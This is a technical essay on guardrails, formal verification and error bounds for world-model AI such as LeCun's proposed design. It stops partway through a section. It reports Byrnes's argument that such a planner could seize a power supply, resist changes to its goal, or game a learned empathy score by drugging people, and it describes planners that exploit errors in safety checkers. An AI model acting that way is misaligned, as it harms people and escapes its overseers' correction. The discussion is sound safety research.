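In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct", so that it would protect people as a mother protects a baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI. He considers two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simple ones, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. One of the simple ones is "Don't run people over", quoted from the same post in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

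As cost terms, these guardrails differ greatly in what they must extract from the latent state.

| Guardrail | What the cost has to compute from the latent state |
|---|---|
| θ0 ≤ 1 | One joint angle |
| Don't run people over | The position and speed of the robot and of every person nearby, including people the camera can't see |
| Submission to humans | Who may give instructions, what they want, how conflicting instructions rank, and whether the predicted state complies |
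| Empathy | How each person feels, and how to weigh one person's feelings against another's |

Submission is hard to specify partly because a snapshot doesn't show it. A person who said "stop" a minute ago may look the same as one who said nothing, so the latent state must carry the instruction forward. Also, if the cost is low whenever the arm disobeys nobody, a plan that knocks over the microphone scores well, because nobody can give an order afterwards. To rule out such plans, the designer would have to base the cost on what people would say if they could, which is a counterfactual.

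For empathy, LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a low cost when the robot perceives joy in nearby humans and a high cost when it perceives their pain. A camera records faces and posture, so the cost would depend on feelings estimated from appearance. Nobody has a formula for the two guardrails that LeCun considers imperative, while the low-level rules are much closer to conditions that engineers already know how to write.

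### What a fixed formula means after retraining

Let f be the encoder and c the fixed cost. The guardrail forbids an image x when c(f(x)) > 0, so the set of forbidden images depends on both f and c, and making c immutable does not fix f.

Suppose the first entry of the latent state, s₁, equals θ0, and the guardrail is c(s) = max(0, s₁ − 1). After further training, s₁ equals 0.8θ0, which works just as well for prediction if the other modules adapt. The guardrail now penalises the arm only when 0.8θ0 exceeds 1, so it allows angles up to 1.25 instead of 1. An auditor who compares the guardrail's code with the approved version will find no difference. Retraining can also rotate the latent state, after which s₁ may no longer represent θ0 at all. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* worried that the world model might be a "shifting inscrutable mess", and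 asked how anyone could reliably point to something in it.

The simplest fix is to freeze the encoder, so that the first entry keeps its meaning. But a frozen encoder can't learn about anything new. If the arm gets a gripper that wasn't in the encoder's training data, the latent state may represent the pose badly and will continue to do so. Freezing the encoder is also not enough on its own, because the guardrail also applies to predicted states, which come from a predictor that may still be learning.

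Alternatively, engineers can let the encoder change and retrain a decoder d to estimate θ0 from the new latent state s. The guardrail becomes max(0, d(s) − 1), where the formula is fixed but d is learned. Retraining d is easy for the arm because the joint sensor supplies the labels. For an empathy guardrail, people would have to rate thousands of scenes again after every update. Retraining the decoder also makes part of the guardrail trainable, which LeCun wanted to avoid. The arm shouldn't move near anyone until the new decoder has passed its tests.

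Recalibration takes even less work. The engineer keeps the cost function and uses a few labelled poses to choose a new threshold, here 0.8 instead of 1. This works only if the entry still rises with θ0 and depends on nothing else. Suppose the new entry is 0.8θ0 + 0.3θ1, with θ1 anywhere between −1 and 1. To catch every pose with θ0 above 1, the engineer must lower the threshold to 0.5. The pose θ0 = 0.3, θ1 = 1 is then rejected because its entry is 0.54, even though its θ0 is well within the limit.

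### The dispute over the intrinsic cost

Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, thinks the difficulty is much more fundamental. He argues that LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem (Byrnes, 2023).

He starts from the drives that LeCun's paper suggests for the intrinsic cost, which include hunger, pain and curiosity. Hunger, for example, could be a cost for a low battery. If the world model predicts that people might not recharge the machine, the planner can lower its predicted cost by securing a power supply that people don't control. This is an example of instrumental convergence: gaining resources, staying switched on and preventing changes to the goal are useful for almost any goal.

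According to Byrnes, removing these drives wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be essential for the system to learn at all, and a goal that people do want, such as designing a better solar cell, makes the same intermediate steps useful. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either. People who repay kindness do so because they have motives besides hunger and pain, and somebody would have to build those motives into the machine.

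This objection applies to a planner whose model includes people and whose plans extend over days. It doesn't apply to the two-joint arm, which can't secure a power supply in four joint movements. LeCun proposes hierarchical planning to build systems that can plan much further ahead, so it is fair to raise the objection against the systems he wants to build.

Byrnes's second argument does apply to simple systems. He describes how an engineer might build the empathy guardrail. People rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans feel joy, whether one is in pain and whether one is praising the robot. The engineer trains a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freezes the network and puts it in the intrinsic cost. The planner searches for situations with the best score, many of which look nothing like the frames that people rated. In Byrnes's most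 extreme example, the machine straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. They are joyful, thank it deliriously and feel no pain, so the score could be nearly perfect. In a milder example, the machine edits films of happy people until some odd texture gets a better score than any real person does.

The critic has the same weakness. It has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its memory, and the search favours plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

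In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected, correctly according to LeCun's paper, that the cost module receives latent variables from the perception module and the world model, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this could make the ratings harder to collect. If a person is physically comfortable but distressed, the latent state may represent mainly the comfort or mainly the distress, and the raters can't tell which one they are rating. He also asked how an immutable cost could work on variables that keep changing. An encoder that discards textures might block the trick with the films, but the planner could still exploit other errors in the score.

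Another commenter proposed training a simple classifier of feelings on top of a network that had already learned to predict video, so that only a modest number of rated clips would be needed. Byrnes said he had assumed this kind of good practice from the start. A better classifier makes fewer errors, but the search still selects for those that remain.

Roman Leventov replied that a modified version of the design might be alignable. He suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text, so that people would need to understand only these states, not the inner workings of the networks that produce them. He also treated immutability as a matter of degree, with people revising an "immutable" cost slowly and cautiously between versions of the system. Changes to the world model can also be slowed. Its upper levels should change so little, perhaps hardly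 at all in any five-year period, that the critic, the translators and people's own understanding can keep up. Leventov conceded that he didn't know how to start training the translators alongside the critic, but didn't consider this insurmountable.

This answers the question about changing variables reasonably well. For a robot arm, it means releasing the encoder and the guardrail together as one tested version. For a system that should learn continually, freezing its most abstract knowledge for five years gives up much of what LeCun wants from it. The reply answers the other objection less well, because a translator is a learned network too. If the planner finds a state that the translator wrongly describes as "everyone is comfortable", people who read that description will feel reassured when they should be worried.

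*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* offers a more hopeful view of oversight. Since the system plans explicitly, people could check a plan for catastrophic states before the system acts on it, if they understand the world model's hidden states. A commenter replied that understanding them seems extraordinarily hard, though it would be even harder with other approaches.

Byrnes regards the problem as open but not hopeless, because most human brains produce some concern for others, so a mechanism exists. He guesses that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows how to write them. He anticipates the defence that LeCun wrote a vision paper, in which every component is only a sketch. He answers that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, all other work should stop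 until someone had solved the question of whether it would care about people. That standard is reasonable for a machine meant to match human intelligence, though it would be excessive for a robot arm with a one-metre reach.

### A constraint given as an image

AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, instead has the user show the system a picture of what must not happen. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c. A small additional network, the failure projector, maps both z_c and the current latent state into a space where similarity is supposed to reflect closeness to the failure. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the current state counts as a failure.

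The researchers set the threshold by labeling pairs of images as showing the same failure or not, then using conformal prediction to choose a value that catches a chosen share of the matching pairs, such as 99.5%. They also train a safety filter on trajectories that the world model predicts. For each state, the filter estimates how close the system will come to the failure even if it takes the best evasive action. During training, the researchers use random images from the data as the forbidden outcome, so the same filter works for many constraints. In use, the filter overrides an action if the estimate for the next state reaches the threshold.

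The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The forbidden region was a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the place shown in the picture. The researchers started the car from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable. AnySafe's evasive actions kept the car out of the circle in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained for one fixed circle and 98.8% for an adaptable filter that received the car's true position. Without the failure projector, AnySafe's rate was 83.6%, so the raw latent similarities evidently didn't correspond to distance.

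The gap between 99.5% and 92.4% matters when judging such a claim. The 99.5% refers to recognising matching pairs of images and doesn't cover the filter's estimate of what will happen next. The researchers assume that errors in this estimate are marginal, and they prove that the calibrated threshold carries over to the filter if the estimate is perfect. The estimate was imperfect in the simulation, and about one run in thirteen ended inside the circle.

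In the second test, a real robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush while a person steered it. The user's picture showed chocolates lying where they shouldn't be. Over 30 recorded movements, each with its own constraint, the chocolates were within the threshold distance of the forbidden position less than 2% of the time. The researchers also trained three conventional filters, each for one region. When the picture showed a place between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

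A picture is an attractive specification because its content doesn't depend on the encoder. After retraining the encoder, the engineer can encode the same picture again, but must also redo the projector, the threshold and the filter. The researchers haven't tested this, because they kept the real arm's encoder frozen. They also limit their claim to pictures that the world model saw in training.

But a picture doesn't specify which of its features matter. A photograph of the two-joint arm at θ0 = 1.2 might forbid that angle, that hand position, or the arm being next to that person. In AnySafe, the labels determine which features matter, and for the sweeping task they came from the objects' positions. A projector trained on positions would probably ignore whether the arm is holding a brush or a knife. And since each picture forbids only scenes similar to it, the engineer would need many pictures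 to cover every pose beyond θ0 = 1.

### The same scrutiny for formal specifications

Guaranteed-safe AI has a problem similar to the empathy problem, because many of its proposed specifications refer to harm, which has no agreed formalisation. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in an appendix. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility that represents what is normal in the context. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

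Suppose a shelf is falling towards the person, and the arm pushes the person aside and leaves a bruise. Let the utility be 1 for being unhurt, 0.8 for a bruise and 0.2 for being hit by the shelf, with a default of 1. The push causes no harm if the arm's only alternative was to hold still, but it counts as harm if the model also includes the option of catching the shelf. The choice of default can change the result too. Suppose the arm fails to bring a glass of water, which leaves the person's utility at 0.7 instead of 0.9. This is harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6.

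Somebody therefore has to choose the alternatives, the utilities and the default, and reasonable people will choose differently. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that putting it into a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". For a chatbot, they consider forbidding only advice the system "believes" to be harmful. This would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box network, which is about as hard as reading a latent state.

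At level 4 of their scale, a formal specification depends on neural networks as directly as a guardrail does. A verifier may prove that the arm never touches anything the network classifies as a person, but the proof doesn't protect a person the network fails to recognize. Search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the classifier has a 1% chance of missing each dangerous shortcut, independently of the others. A controller that proposes one dangerous shortcut has a 1% chance of getting it past the check. A planner that tries 500 has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that passes, and it prefers that shortcut because it is quick. The formal specification still has an advantage, because its formula shows exactly which concept the network supplies, so testers know what to attack.

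Even a level 3 condition can fail this way, because it is usually a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a strong planner has to meet it.

The limit θ0 ≤ 1 is a proxy for keeping the whole arm away from the person, but the hand can still reach the person if the elbow bends. Suppose the arm has to reach an object at 1.2 radians, inside the person's space. The planner can set θ0 = 1 and θ1 = 0.4. The two links have equal length, so the hand is in the direction θ0 + θ1/2 = 1.2. The verifier certifies this plan because it satisfies the specification, even though the hand hits the person.

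Because the condition uses named variables, an engineer can see the gap and close it:

P≥0.999 [ G≤20 (θ0 ≤ 1 and θ0 + θ1/2 ≤ 1) ]

This keeps both the elbow and the hand on the safe side of the line at 1 radian, as long as the arm doesn't swing round from behind. The rest of the arm stays there too, because it runs straight from shoulder to elbow and from elbow to hand. The arm can still take the long way to the cup, since the hand ends up at 0.9. An error in a trained empathy score can't be repaired this way, because it isn't contained in any single line of the network.

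Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways around the hardest definitions. One is reward learning, which infers what people want from data such as their behaviour, but even unlimited data usually fits several answers. If a demonstrator always keeps the arm below 1, the recordings don't show whether they did so because of the person or out of habit. Another is to formalise safety for the whole system rather than for each component. A car can have a precise rule against collisions even though nobody can define correct object recognition. For the arm, the rule might be to keep 0.3 metres away from anything the depth sensor detects, which avoids defining a person. But the arm has to touch the cup, so the rule needs an exception, which requires a way to recognise cups.

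Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a formal framework related to LeCun's submission guardrail. It treats the human and the machine as two players with the same reward function, which only the human knows, so the machine does best by attending to what the human does and says. A verifier could check that the machine benefits the human in this game. The result would depend on a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that many of the difficulties of reward learning also arise here.

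They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective, so these difficulties aren't unique to theirs. AI systems could help, they suggest, by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the two versions of the arm's limit, such a tool could return the pose θ0 = 1, θ1 = 0.4. A person can look at that pose and decide which version is right without reading either formula.

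## Proving a plan safe when the model is a neural network

Suppose the engineer has a JEPA that predicts the latent states a plan would produce, and a decoder that reads θ0 from each of them. A tool then proves by calculation alone that the decoded angle stays at or below 1 for all 20 predicted steps. This proof covers only the two networks' combined output for these inputs. Showing that the real link also stays at or below 1 requires evidence about how far the arm's motion can differ from the predictions.

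### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. It proves that every allowed input meets the condition, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. The verifier calculates, layer by layer, what outputs the network can produce from the whole set, because trying the inputs one by one would take far too long.

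A tiny network illustrates the method. It computes the distance |x|, where x is the link's displacement from a reference pose and lies between −1 and 1. Its two units use ReLU, a common function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The units are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the network outputs y = h₁ + h₂. The true output lies between 0 and 1.

The simplest verifier tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is sound but twice as high as it needs to be, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1 for the same x.

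Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these upper bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. Some other tools do something similar by enclosing all possible outputs in geometric shapes.

Where the lines are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. Each ReLU in the example is exactly a straight line when x is above 0 and when x is below 0, so splitting there loses no precision. The verifier keeps splitting any case it can't yet settle, which is called branch and bound. Each unit that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion. The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs them on graphics processors. It won the field's annual competition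 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026.

### Why the bounds loosen

If the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −a and a, the verifier's linear upper bound is a/2 too high at zero. This slack widens the range of inputs that the verifier must allow for in the next layer, which adds more slack there. Deeper networks therefore tend to get looser bounds, unless the verifier splits the problem into more cases.

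Repeated prediction has the same effect. If a predictor has 6 layers and the plan has 20 steps, the verifier has to bound a network of 120 layers. Simple interval bounds can become useless even without any ReLUs. Suppose the latent state is two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and every step rotates it by 45 degrees. The possible states form a square, and after one rotation its corners reach √2 along each axis. The verifier encloses the rotated square in a larger upright one and repeats this at each step. After eight steps the true states are back where they started, but the bounds are (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid this because rotation is a linear operation, but they still loosen at every ReLU in every step.

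An engineer can sometimes avoid the long chain by proving a property of a single step. The engineer looks for a set of states that includes the starting state but no state with θ0 above 1, and from which every step leads back into the set. The arm then stays in the set for any number of steps. For a moving arm, the set must also limit the speed, because a link at 0.99 that is turning quickly can't stop in time. The verifier has to examine the predictor only once, but over the whole set instead of a small region around one state, and somebody has to find a suitable set.

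### What the tools can handle

In the 2025 competition, seven tools attempted 25 benchmarks. These six show the range:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label of an image stays the same when selected pixels change |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | The label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly, for example by 0.01 mm |
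| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions meets set conditions |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A controller keeps a system within its limits |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. Some VGGNet16 properties concern a change to a single pixel of one image, while cersyve requires its property to hold across an entire bounded state space. The type of network also affects how hard a proof is. The transformer benchmark uses models with only two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and these models label only about 60% of images correctly. Some learned world models, such as DINO-WM, use a transformer as their predictor.

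The two smallest benchmarks, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, are the most relevant to the arm. Each cersyve network combines a system's dynamics, controller and safety limits, and the verifier has to prove the one-step property described above. LSNC-ReLU uses a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor's dynamics, and the verifier has to show that a quantity falls as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. So the tools can handle learned dynamics and a controller together when the state consists of a few known variables, but none of the 25 benchmarks involved a JEPA planning from images.

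Even writing down a property of a long plan was awkward until recently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old standard format couldn't express conditions that involve several applications of the same network. To state the limit on a 20-step plan, an engineer would have had to join 20 copies of the predictor into one large network. A new version of the format, released in 2026, removes this restriction, but the bounds still loosen as much as before.

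The verifiers themselves can be wrong. In the regular track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 cases, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample, and the organisers recorded no errors for it. They recorded 55 incorrect or unsupported results for SobolBox, which relies on sampling, as well as five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. One benchmark consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so any claimed proof probably reveals a bug. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that others can check, so most people who rely on a verdict of "proved" have to trust the tool that produced it. Kaulen and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal.

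Rounding creates a further gap, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. The 2025 organisers found inputs that broke a condition on one computer but not on another because they rounded differently. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on fixed software and allowed for output differences of up to 0.0001, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. This is a minor problem for the arm, because an engineer can prove a limit of 0.99 instead of 1.

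### How prediction errors grow

Now suppose the verifier is perfect and has bounded every predicted angle exactly. The engineer still needs to know how far the real angle can be from the predicted one. Let ε be the largest error that the model makes in one step when it starts from the correct state. Let L be the growth factor, the most by which one step of the model can multiply a difference between two starting states. If eₜ is the largest possible error after t steps, then

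eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε

because the model carries its old error forward and adds a new one. Starting from a correct state, the error after n steps is at most

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

(or nε if L is exactly 1). The slow movement from the earlier proof starts at 0.5 and has a predicted final angle of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for errors. For simplicity, we assume that all errors are in radians of θ0 and that ε is 0.01.

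| Growth factor L | Error bound after 20 steps | Highest possible final angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 1.47 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 | 2.77 |

With a growth factor of 1.2, the error bound of 1.87 is too large to be useful when the limit is 1. The planner would have to aim for a final angle of −0.87 or less, even though the arm starts at 0.5. The engineer could certify the first ten steps, after which the predicted angle is 0.7 and the error is at most 0.26. To certify all 20, the one-step error would have to be about 0.0005, nearly 19 times smaller.

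The bound is pessimistic because the real error reaches 1.87 only if every new error pushes in the same direction and every step enlarges the old error by the full 20%. If the arm's motion damps out small differences and the model has learned this, the growth factor L can be below 1. In that case the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the plan is.

A neural-network verifier can help with L, which is a property of the network, but it can't supply ε, which measures how far the network's predictions differ from the arm's behavior. Estimating ε from the model's errors on recorded movements may not be reliable, because the planner chooses movements differently from the people or programs that made the recordings.

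### Planners look for errors without meaning to

A planner selects actions with a low predicted cost. The prediction can be low because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the planner has no way to distinguish the two. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how such errors arise when planners use gradients to adjust actions. The model is typically trained on expert demonstrations, but nothing keeps the planner's actions similar to the experts'. The search therefore moves into latent states that were rare or absent in training, where the model makes large errors that accumulate over the steps of the plan.

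The average error on test data can hide this. Suppose the model is off by 0.001 radians on 999 of 1,000 possible plans and by a full radian on the last one, a shortcut through the person's space that it wrongly predicts to be clear. The average error is about 0.002 radians. A planner that compares all 1,000 plans selects the shortcut because it looks quick and safe, so the error on the plan it carries out is about 500 times the average.

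In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect on published world models. Their main planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In one task, Wall, an agent had to get through a door into another room, while DINO-WM made the predictions.

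The plans' success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though their predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two plans was about 85% of the difference in predicted cost. By round 20 it was only 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly for errors in the model.

The final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that an earlier round had solved. On Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm, it failed on 47% of such problems with a JEPA called LeWorldModel (LeWM). The failure rate varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that the researchers tested. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of these it failed on none.

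To detect plans that rely on model errors, Tian and colleagues tried to separate good plans from bad ones using the predicted cost and several measures of how unusual the predicted states were. On Wall, these measures did little better than guessing because the search had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of problems lost on Wall from 52% to 37%. The restriction made no difference on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

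The researchers traced the failures on Wall to faulty training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the planner succeeded on 82% of the problems. Validation data from the same recordings can't reveal this kind of fault.

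They also found a repair that doesn't require anyone to know about the fault. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action that would lead from one to the other. If the estimate disagrees with the action in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%, but on Reacher only from 37% to 41%. The penalty discourages plans whose actions don't match their predicted states, but it doesn't limit how wrong the remaining plans can be.

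Frequent replanning also hides the problem. When the agent stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan, it succeeded on 88% of Wall problems without the check. A second plan can help an agent get through a door, but a robot arm beside a person also needs its first plan to be safe. These experiments measured whether the agent reached a goal, not whether it stayed safe. However, a guardrail term is part of the same predicted cost, so the planner can exploit errors in it too.

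Robustness tests also show that prediction error is a poor guide. The brittleness that Tech Times reported in May 2026 comes from tests on *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark platform that LeCun helped to develop. Maes and colleagues tested three world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and changed one feature of the scene at a time.

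| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

The same paper reports a 94% success rate for LeWM on Push-T in its main comparison, so the 50.8% presumably comes from a harder set-up, and the drops are more informative than the starting level. Changing the background colour, which doesn't affect how the block moves, cut the success rates of LeWM and PLDM by more than half.

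Maes and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans in four settings, from training scenes to scenes with everything changed. The errors were larger in the unfamiliar settings, but within each setting successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors. A developer therefore can't show that plans work, let alone that they are safe, by reporting a low prediction error.

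One response is to assume the model is wrong and plan for the worst outcome. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that existing latent safety filters rely on the model's ordinary predictions and may therefore overestimate safety. Their method lets a simulated opponent alter each predicted transition to make the outcome as bad as possible. In one example, a hidden fault sometimes reverses a car's steering. A right turn that should avoid an obstacle could then take the car into it, so the robust choice is to drive straight ahead where that is safe whether or not the fault occurs.

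This is the learned counterpart of the limit on the motor's disturbance, but an engineer can't measure a disturbance to a latent state with a sensor. If the opponent can make any small change to the latent numbers, it can produce states that correspond to nothing physical, and every action looks dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy therefore allow only changes close to the model's predicted distribution, exclude states unlike the training data, and use conformal prediction to set the size of the allowed changes. On a real robot arm, their safety filter reduced the share of tasks that failed from 44% to 13%.

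### Verifying a smaller model instead

Another approach is to prove the property on a much smaller model with a finite number of states, instead of on the large network. The engineer learns the small model, measures how far it is from the original system, and adjusts the proven result for that difference.

A finite model is easy to check over many steps. Let fₖ(s) be the probability that the arm passes the limit within k steps from state s. If s is already past the limit, fₖ(s) is 1. Otherwise f₀(s) is 0, and

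fₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) fₖ(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the arm's controller. A computer works through all the states 20 times and has the exact answer for 20 steps, with none of the slack that builds up in a neural network.

To apply this result to the real arm, suppose that in every situation the small model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most 0.001 in total. Over 20 steps, the real probability of failure can then exceed the calculated one by at most 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. If the calculation gives 0.0005, the real arm fails with a probability of at most 0.0205. This bound is valid but far above the required 0.001, and almost all of it comes from the small model's error.

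Choosing the states by hand rarely works for larger systems. Two angles and two speeds with 100 values each give 100 million states, and a six-joint arm would need 10²⁴. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) train a network to group the states. They start with a policy that a neural network learned by trial and error, and produce a small discrete model and a simplified policy that runs on it. Training reduces the difference between the system's behavior and the discrete model's predictions. The method was up to ten times faster than its predecessor, and the researchers used the discrete models to check simple properties about the time until a failure.

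Their guarantee has the form

average difference ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ)

The left side is the average, over the states the policy visits, of the largest difference between the real system and the discrete model in any property the theory covers. L_R is the average error in predicted rewards and L_P the average error in predicted transitions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later events. If rewards play no part and L_P is 0.001, the bound is about 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and 0.009 for γ = 0.9.

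The second figure looks much better, but it gives less weight to later events. An event t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, so with γ = 0.9 a collision at step 20 has only 12% of the weight of a collision now. The bound is tight because it largely ignores the end of the plan, and giving the end its proper weight would loosen it.

A more serious limitation is that the bound is an average. A second inequality applies to any two real states that share a discrete state, but it multiplies the bound by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. For two states that the arm visits 0.1% of the time each, the bound of 0.009 becomes 0.009 × 2,000 = 18, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A well-behaved arm spends very little time near the person, so the guarantee is weakest for the states that matter most to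 the engineer.

Delgrange and colleagues also make assumptions that are easier to meet in a simulator than at a bench. The grouping must preserve labels, so it can never group a state with θ0 above 1 with one below. Training therefore needs a reliable source for the label, such as the joint sensor. The process must also be ergodic, which roughly means the system keeps returning to the same states in the long run. A simulation that restarts after every collision can satisfy this, but restarting a real system doesn't undo a person's injury.

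The guarantee also holds for only one policy. If a planner chooses different actions, the arm visits different states, and the measured errors no longer apply. Delgrange (2026) acknowledges this in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calling current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot learns in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there.

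Delgrange proposes that the robot keep measuring the abstraction error as it works. Where the error is large or unknown, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified, shorten the planning horizon or ask for more data. This would address the weakness, as long as the robot can detect that the shortcut is unfamiliar. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment with the complete system, so it gives reason to pursue the approach but doesn't yet support a safety claim.

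### What cheaper proofs change

Much of the work in these methods is searching for a set of states that the arm never leaves, a good way to split cases, or a proof that connects a small model to a large one. As with formal proofs, an untrusted AI system can do much of this searching if a reliable checker tests what it finds. In the cersyve benchmark, machine learning already produces the proposed safety certificates, and a verifier then tests them. Better search methods also help. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique more than halved the running time for some proofs of stability.

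Language models can also write the world model as a program, called a code world model. Delgrange proposes a cycle in which a verifier checks each program and returns counterexamples, and the robot acts on the revised program and collects new observations. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow, and errors in the abstraction or the specification may grow with each round.

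In this cycle, only the observations can show that the program is wrong about the world. A program can pass verification even if it leaves out the forklifts or gear wear.

Two results from 2026 show that a correct proof doesn't guarantee that its premises are true. The LeJEPA theorem has a computer-checked proof, but the theorem didn't apply to images from a trained policy because they violated its assumptions. In the Wall experiment, DINO-WM predicted that many plans would reach the goal when they ended on the wrong side of the wall. A verifier could have correctly proved that the network computes exactly those predictions. The plans improved after the researchers corrected errors in the position data that no proof about the network would have revealed.

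Reducing the computation a proof needs also leaves the specification unchanged. A proof that θ0 never exceeds 1 covers only the first link, so the hand can still reach the person.

But because these proofs take little computation, engineers can use them to work out what to measure. A computer can search for the largest ε at which each plan remains safe. For the slow movement with a growth factor of 1.2, that value is about 0.0005 radians. If the joint sensor is accurate only to 0.001 radians, the engineer knows before running any tests that its readings can't establish an error bound that small, and can shorten the plan or buy a better sensor.

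## Bounding a learned model's errors with data

Engineers can measure a world model's prediction errors even if they can't interpret its internals. Split conformal prediction turns these measurements into an error margin with a stated coverage rate, which is the share of future cases whose error stays within the margin. The method doesn't depend on how the model works, so it can be applied to a JEPA, a physics simulator or a set of guesses, though a bad model will get a wide margin.

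### A margin from 99 runs

Suppose a JEPA predicts the arm's latent states for a 20-step plan and a decoder reads θ0 from each. The engineer runs 99 plans that neither network saw in training, while the joint sensor records the real angles. Each run's score is the largest gap between the predicted and the real θ0 at any of the 20 steps. The engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the margin.

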